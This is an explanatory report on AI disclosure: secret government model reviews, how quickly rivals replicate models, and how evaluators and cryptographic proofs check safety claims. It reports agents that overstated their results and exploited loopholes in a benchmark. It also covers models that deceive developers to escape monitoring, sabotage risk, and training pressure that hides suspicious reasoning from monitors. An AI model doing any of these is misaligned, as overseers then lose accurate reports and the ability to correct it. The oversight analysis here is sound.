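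The July version of the FRONTIER Act included model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). How much incident reports reveal depends on what counts as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the draft of a separate federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have counted serious failures even if nobody was hurt, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, which the state laws include. Regulators would have heard about more near misses but might not have heard about some of the most worrying behaviour.

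### The government's own secret

The federal government already reviews some models before release, under rules it won't publish. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, refusing to take part could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

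Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework around 1 August and decided to give the details only to participating companies. The public doesn't know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or which partners get early access, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The June order allows the government to classify the tests that determine whether a model is covered, and leaves that decision to the director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

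Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the value of the records is "measured in weeks" because new models are going through the review now.

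The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It then agreed with Protect Democracy on a narrower search, and on 30 October declined to release the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, goes through the government's index of what it kept back:

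| Withheld records | Pages | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May, covering legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential customer lists |

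The government said it could not release any part of these 60 pages. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company that knows the test questions could train its model on them, and details of a cyber test might help an attacker. The list of partners could also reveal a developer's customers, which is ordinary commercial information.

Those reasons don't obviously cover everything in the framework. The government could presumably say how long a review lasts, what a company may do if it disagrees with the result, and what happens if it refuses to take part, without revealing any test questions. It could also say which law it relies on. A voluntary scheme may need little legal authority, but outsiders can't judge how voluntary this one is without reading its terms. The only record the government identified on the question is a draft order written before the framework existed.

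California requires a developer that redacts a safety document to publish the rest and explain what it removed. The Freedom of Information Act also requires the federal government to justify what it withholds. The government did this in the index but published none of the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

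## Which published facts have helped others replicate models

OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 three years later, partly because it believed that such details help competitors. Several past cases in which developers tried to match a model that another had announced help test that belief. Competitors seem to have gained most from learning that the model worked at all. Their main obstacle was a shortage of chips and experienced staff.

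### When knowledge does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea. A capable physicist who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb can work out many of the details. Merely showing that something is possible may also encourage others to try it. Even when an idea is already public, drawing attention to it can help an adversary, who no longer has to search for the most promising idea.

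Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. OpenAI took that risk when it hid o1's reasoning.

Bostrom catalogues only the harms of information. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) weigh the harms and benefits of publishing research that people could misuse. Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can use a discovery but could not make it themselves. Publication helps defenders only if a remedy exists and they have the resources to spread it.

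The balance therefore varies by field. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. But in 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in the system. Publishing a centrifuge design is worse still, because it helps a country make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter against one.

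AI companies can patch a software flaw that leaks facts about their models, but they cannot withdraw a training method after rivals have read about it. For example, within about three months of a private warning, Google and OpenAI restricted the API leak that had revealed the width of OpenAI's models.

Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI research is generally harder to defend against than a software flaw, because it often relies on people's habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant share of cases. They argue for this without measuring it, and they consider only deliberate misuse. They also say security should be only one factor in deciding whether to publish, since openness has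 other benefits, such as helping outsiders hold AI labs to account.

Researchers often defend publishing a finding by saying that somebody else would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence because every researcher could use it, and they advise researchers to ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. They do accept that publication does less damage when attackers could make the discovery themselves, and Carlini and colleagues relied on this argument when they published the API leak.

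### How GPT-2 and GPT-3 spread

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages over the following months and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Before it had finished, two master's students at Brown University trained and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make holding back the weights futile.

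The students showed that a small team could replicate GPT-2 from what OpenAI had published. OpenAI's delay in releasing the weights still held back people who lacked the skill or money to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that weights are especially useful to people who can't afford the training.

The spread of GPT-3 is better documented. For Rethink Priorities' 2022 report *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied nine models, estimated their costs and consulted about 30 experts. OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training process and settings in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Within seven months DeepMind, a lab owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication and was about 2 percent less accurate on average across 14 tests.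 EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when Cottier wrote.

The main obstacle to replication was compute, followed by finding people with the right experience. Cottier estimates that OpenAI used $49 million worth of compute on GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs. Meta used only $6 million worth on OPT-175B, partly because its newer chips were up to six times as efficient. In an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as staff.

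Money and skill could partly replace each other. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3, because that budget required efficient training with few failed attempts. With about $10 million, a developer could have afforded more mistakes and might have managed with four people with two years' combined experience of training large models.

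The published details saved much less. Cottier estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's settings cut the compute needed for a replication by about 8 percent (with a range of 1 to 20 percent), or $480,000 on a $6 million project. OpenAI did not publish its training code, but Cottier thinks public code would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta, which probably had more resources and talent, only two weeks. A ready-made dataset, or the code to prepare one, would have saved EleutherAI about four weeks.

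Google and DeepMind needed none of this help, since they already had the chips, engineers and data. But according to Cottier, they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken six months to discover this, with a range of one to 18 months. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the later projects more than anything else, including donated compute and open-source tools.

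Many of these estimates span a factor of ten, and Cottier warns that some conclusions rest on intuition and a small set of similar models. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, since even at the low end of Cottier's range, compute cost three times as much as staff.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed far less about o1 in September 2024 than it had about GPT-3. It said in the announcement that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing before answering. Charts showed that the model did better on competition mathematics with more of this training and more time to think, but OpenAI gave no compute figures. It also published a few examples of the reasoning, but did not describe the training data, the algorithm or how it had scored the model's attempts.

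DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, along with the model's weights and a paper on its training. The team began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, explains that the team gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning. A program checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format.

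The model wrote several answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where *r_i* is the reward for answer *i* and sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose one answer out of four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

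R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team fixed this. They first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next they had the model write many answers, kept the best, added material on other subjects, and trained the model on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The team had also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through possible steps as a chess program does, but neither worked well enough.

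In its announcement, OpenAI gave none of this recipe, but it did tell rivals that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked and kept improving with scale. That would have made a large experiment easier to justify. How much this helped DeepSeek is uncertain, because the company already had the algorithm and may have been working toward the same approach. OpenAI offers distillation as another explanation, which DeepSeek denies.

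DeepSeek could also move quickly because it already had a strong base model, V3. It later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, a small fraction of what Meta had spent on OPT-175B. A company with a good base model could try to match o1 without paying to train another one from scratch.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), o1 remained the leading model for a little over three months, less than a third as long as GPT-4. OpenAI had kept the training recipe secret in both cases, so secrecy alone can't explain why GPT-4 stayed ahead for so much longer. (A model can also lose the lead to its own developer's next model.)

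### Possibility, approach, settings and weights

The three cases differ in what OpenAI made public.

| Information | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That such a model is possible | Published | Published | Published |
| Which approach works | Published | Published | Published in outline |
| Exact settings | Published in part | Published | Withheld |
| Weights | Released in stages | Withheld | Withheld |
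| Later models from others | Brown students' version, the same year | Gopher after 7 months, OPT-175B after 23 | R1 after 4 months |

DeepSeek matched o1 sooner than DeepMind or Meta matched GPT-3, although OpenAI had disclosed much less about o1. Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly when the companies had different resources. But if knowing a model's exact settings largely determined how fast others could match it, GPT-3 should have been matched sooner than o1.

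A developer can't sell a model and also hide that it works, because any customer can test it. But the developer can delay the news by keeping the model private. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for an estimated four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, and Cottier believes both delays slowed the spread of similar models.

Knowing which approach works is most useful to a company that already has the chips and staff, because it can avoid using them on approaches that fail. Cottier estimates that DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to balance a model's size against its training data cut the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. A discovery on that scale can be worth far more than a list of settings, and there is much more reason to keep it secret than to hide a model's number of layers.

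Exact settings matter more to less experienced teams, which have fewer people able to find good ones. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings for its own, smaller model. The saving from knowing the settings also grows with the cost of training, so saving 8 percent on a billion-dollar project would be worth $80 million. That is a serious commercial reason to keep them secret, but a group that can't raise the other $920 million still can't build the model.

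Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use it without paying to train it. Cottier was 85 percent confident that only AI companies with more than $10 million, or their partners, had built models like GPT-3 by 2022. After developers released the weights of such models, hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run one. One copy of BLOOM, an open model of similar size, cost about $240 a day to run and could produce 150 million words in that time.

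People can run a model without learning how to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable models whose weights anyone can download and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Releasing the weights spread these models' abilities, but the developers kept part of the method private.

### Can agents build from a description?

OpenAI announced GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1 before AI agents could do much of a research engineer's work. If agents can now turn a paper into working code, replicating a model takes fewer skilled staff, and published descriptions become more useful to groups like EleutherAI.

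*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment on whether agents can themselves invent new ways to improve a trained model. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then compared their results with those of a recent method developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

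GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Sol achieved 35 percent by a more generous count, but its method made training much slower, and most of the advantage disappeared when Epoch compared results after equal time. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs, which gave them more chances to get a better score by luck, and overstated the success and originality of their work in their reports.

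Epoch also tested models that had information about the human method, which is closer to what happens when a developer publishes a method. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised details of the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the paper.

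So a full description was not enough for these agents to reproduce the method's benefit. But the experiment covers only one method, and asking for something new may have discouraged Astra and Fable 5.1 from copying it. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the result could soon be out of date.

Agents have done better on smaller problems. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the previous best solution to the task of training a small image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. The model also exploited loopholes in the task. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar exercise without internet access and found that no agent produced a fundamentally new method. The best solutions combined ingredients like those already in the literature. That skill is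 still useful to an imitator, who mainly needs to make known methods work.

There is less evidence on replicating whole papers. *Deep Dive* (2026), an unsigned web article, describes a system called AutoSOTA that reproduced and improved dozens of new papers during a computer vision conference. If that is accurate, agents can already reproduce some published methods cheaply. But researchers in that field often publish their code, and the experiments are tiny compared with training a leading language model.

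The Decoder article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. However, Sol could use OpenAI's existing model and systems, which an outsider with a copy of the system card would not have.

Agents can replace some of the engineers that Cottier's replicators lacked, but they don't supply the chips, which were the bigger obstacle. Agents also speed up work at the companies that outsiders are trying to catch. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. So even if agents make replication easier, followers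 won't necessarily get closer to the leaders.

### Why open models are only months behind

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored as well as the best closed model had 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

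Other measurements give longer gaps. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from about three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 measurement. Barry reported a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

*How far behind are open models* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private tests, which developers can't see. Some open models may owe part of their public scores to training on similar questions. Edwards and Emberson add that closed labs don't always release their best models, so the true gap is probably larger than their figure.

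Open models have stayed within months of the leading ones even though leading developers have disclosed less about their models since GPT-3. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how long secrets take to get out. It has widened slightly since October 2025, which could equally reflect greater secrecy or faster progress at the leading labs.

Followers benefit from cheaper training even when the leaders publish nothing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. They imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months. With a halving time of eight months, the compute needed after *t* months is

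*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × 2^(−*t*/8).

A developer that starts four months after a rival would then need about 71 percent as much compute for the same result. Followers learn some of those better methods from publications and find others themselves.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 suggests that a follower can match a leading model with much less training compute. It appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index, a smaller difference than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about 11 times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If that figure is roughly right, Moonshot had better methods, learned from other companies' models, or both, but the scores can't show which.

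Open developers also learn from one another. DeepSeek published R1's weights and much of its method, and the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time. The measured gap includes any effect of that disclosure, which is unrelated to how much OpenAI or Anthropic puts in a system card. To isolate the effect of system cards, researchers would need to compare similar models whose developers had revealed very different amounts, but the leading closed labs now all withhold much the same information.

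## Checking safety claims without publishing the internals

A developer that won't publish a model's internals can still let a few outsiders examine them and report whether its safety claims are true. It can also use cryptography or special chips to prove something about the model without revealing the model itself. The public then doesn't have to rely only on the developer's word, but it has to trust the reviewers or the technology, and it usually sees only a small part of the evidence.

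### A reviewer who reads the full report

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report covered sabotage, the danger that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave the full text to METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR also saw sample test data and a review by Anthropic's staff.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the removed passages in general terms. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic removed them to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed with both reasons, and found that publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every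 removal where it occurred, so readers know the rest of the text is intact.

Only the removals about differences between models mattered to METR's conclusions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, citing an estimate of the growth in "effective compute". This measure counts better training methods as extra computing power, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles the effective compute of the same chips. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that METR received the estimate, but it omits the number. METR could not directly verify the number.

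The review did lead to one important correction. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. As Google's faulty training run shows, a model under such pressure may learn to stop writing suspicious reasoning down. To check Anthropic's other answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published.

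In February 2026, Anthropic removed five passages from a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted all five removals but found the stated reasons for two of them imprecise. One passage removed to protect intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and the public safety passage also concerned Anthropic's own security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

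Marked removals are only part of what the public doesn't see. Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which did not judge whether those answers belonged in the report. Some were significant. Anthropic told METR that its scan for reinforcement learning tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and that flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR included both facts in its review.

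A company can also give a misleading impression without removing a passage. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

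### Assessors inside the company

A reviewer of a finished report depends on what the company chose to write. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model has a similar weakness. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo argues that tests just before release could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face incident.

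In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators examine the information and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

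Six METR employees received company hardware and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is a real change from earlier in 2026, when Anthropic could have blocked METR's entire review of the Opus 4.6 report. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

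OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, names four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
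|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as saved copies of models, training data and monitoring records |
| Veto | None | OpenAI can't demand cuts from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable |
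| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay | METR's November report appeared a week after its work ended | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that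 no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but that would still give lawmakers and journalists something to ask about. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

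METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will take samples from copies of the model saved during the run and choose what to look for. This narrow task could reveal more about that run than general access would in the same time. Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse models' internal computations mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

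METR's November report found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. To produce it, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts, and its report included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

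Some of the numbers are public. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can debate these figures, but METR found other, unpublished evidence more persuasive.

METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. This makes the cuts a bigger problem for readers. They need only trust a reviewer's honesty when the reviewer copies a number from a company's records, but when the evidence is ambiguous, they also have to trust the reviewer's judgement, and other experts can't offer a second opinion without seeing the evidence.

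A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic about the cuts. Replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The refusal is harder to defend than the cuts, because parliamentary committees can take evidence in private and don't build AI models. Anthropic may have feared a leak, but it could have offered the members a limited briefing.

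### Testing by a government institute

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models for developers. They see how an unreleased model behaves and the developer sees the results, but the public may get only a summary. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had worked with both and with private testers, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as final release candidates. It said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

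That wording leaves the decision to OpenAI. METR can tell readers when a company has removed something important, but a reader of a system card can't tell whether a short paragraph on government tests covers all the findings or only the favourable ones. An institute can solve this by publishing its own account, if its agreement with the developer allows it.

Governments have secret knowledge that private reviewers generally lack. An official who knows how a weapon works can judge whether a model's advice about it is dangerously accurate, without showing the correct answer to the developer or anyone else. Keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training on them. But this secrecy makes the results hard to check. If an institute reports that a model failed 40 of 50 classified questions, outsiders can't tell whether the questions were well chosen.

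Officials may also want a domestic company to succeed, or want to use the model themselves. The US government keeps both the rules and the tests secret in its review of new models, so outsiders can't judge whether it treats companies alike. A company that gives one part of a government access may also refuse another. In the letter refusing the Commons committee, White said Anthropic greatly valued its work with the AI Security Institute.

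### Fingerprints, proofs and sealed chips

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, the file's fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the file completely changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a model's weights on the day it tests the model. In a later dispute, an investigator with access to the stored weights could recompute the fingerprint and check whether the developer had swapped them.

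A plain fingerprint doesn't protect a secret that is easy to guess. If a developer published the fingerprint of its model's number of layers, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and find the match. The developer therefore combines the secret *m* with a long random number *r* before applying the hash function *H*:

*C* = *H*(*m*, *r*).

Publishing *C* reveals nothing about *m* but commits the developer to it. If the developer later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can check that they produce *C*.

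Fingerprinting a model takes little computing time, even for the largest models. At a billion bytes a second, a computer would need about 33 minutes to fingerprint a model with a trillion two-byte weights. But a fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed, not that the file is safe or that the model answering customers is the one in the file.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses the second of these gaps. Its prototype, FlashProve, lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a particular answer came from it. The proof is zero-knowledge, so the customer can check it without learning the weights.

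Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *M*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can choose a random list of numbers, *v*, and test whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Mv*.

If *M* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 50 million. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and disguise the numbers so that the checker never sees them.

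Checking a proof is easy, but producing one takes the provider a lot of computation. The largest model reported for FlashProve is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip can produce proofs for it at 110 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about nine seconds. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, an answer that costs one cent to produce would cost roughly 70 to 95 cents to prove.

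Providers could save most of this by proving only a random sample of answers. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5 percent of its answers, and a customer demands proof for 1 percent of them, chosen after they arrive. Each answer then has a 0.05 percent chance of being both false and checked. Over 10,000 answers, the chance of catching the provider at least once is

1 − 0.9995^10,000 ≈ 99.3 percent.

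The proofs would add 70 to 95 percent to the provider's running costs, which is still a lot, but much less than proving everything.

Such proofs could show customers that the model behind an API is the one described in the system card. An evaluator could publish its results with the fingerprint of the model it tested, and customers could later demand proof that their answers came from the same model. This needs the provider's active cooperation, unlike checking the signatures in a model's log-probabilities.

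A proof of this kind does not show whether the model behaves well or how the developer trained it. It may also reveal part of the design, because the checker usually has to know which calculation the proof covers. Most systems therefore hide the weights but not the architecture.

Sealed hardware can run a secret test on a secret model using fewer resources. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, then sign a statement identifying the program. A government institute could load its secret questions into this area, and a developer could load its secret weights. The chip would release only a signed score, such as 430 correct answers out of 500, with the model's fingerprint attached. Both sides would have to inspect the program first, since it could be written to hide the weights or the questions in its output.

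A secure chip runs the model in the ordinary way, so this method should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But both sides have to trust the chip's maker, and someone with physical possession of the machine may find a way to read what is inside. That is a serious weakness if the developer being tested keeps the machine on its own premises. A neutral data centre would reduce that risk, but the developer would then have to send its most valuable file, the model's weights, off-site in encrypted form.

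### Leaks and dependence

Every reviewer who learns a secret could leak it. METR may be a tempting target because it holds secrets from several rival developers. METR (2026) gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on a model see its output. It warns its staff that even denying access to a model can reveal something. If they deny testing one company's model, then refusing to comment on another's can suggest that they are testing it. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, which suggests that they happen, though not that a secret ever reached a rival.

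A published review can leak information too. Anthropic read METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report before publication, and METR reworded one minor criticism that would have revealed too much about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. If assessors work inside the company, the risk of a leak is lower because the documents can stay on the company's machines. Giving six more people access also adds little to the risk from a large company's own staff. The risk seems manageable with a few careful assessors, but it would grow if dozens of organisations had the same access.

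An evaluator's dependence on the developer is harder to guard against. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

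METR tries to stay independent partly through how it is funded. It relies on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It took no payment for its work at Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. These rules remove the most obvious reason to please a company, but METR still depends on companies for access.

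METR admits that this affects its work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and information. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any company could have withdrawn without public notice before agreeing to what METR would disclose about that company. METR says its need for good relations with the companies shaped that arrangement and made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It still stands by its conclusions.

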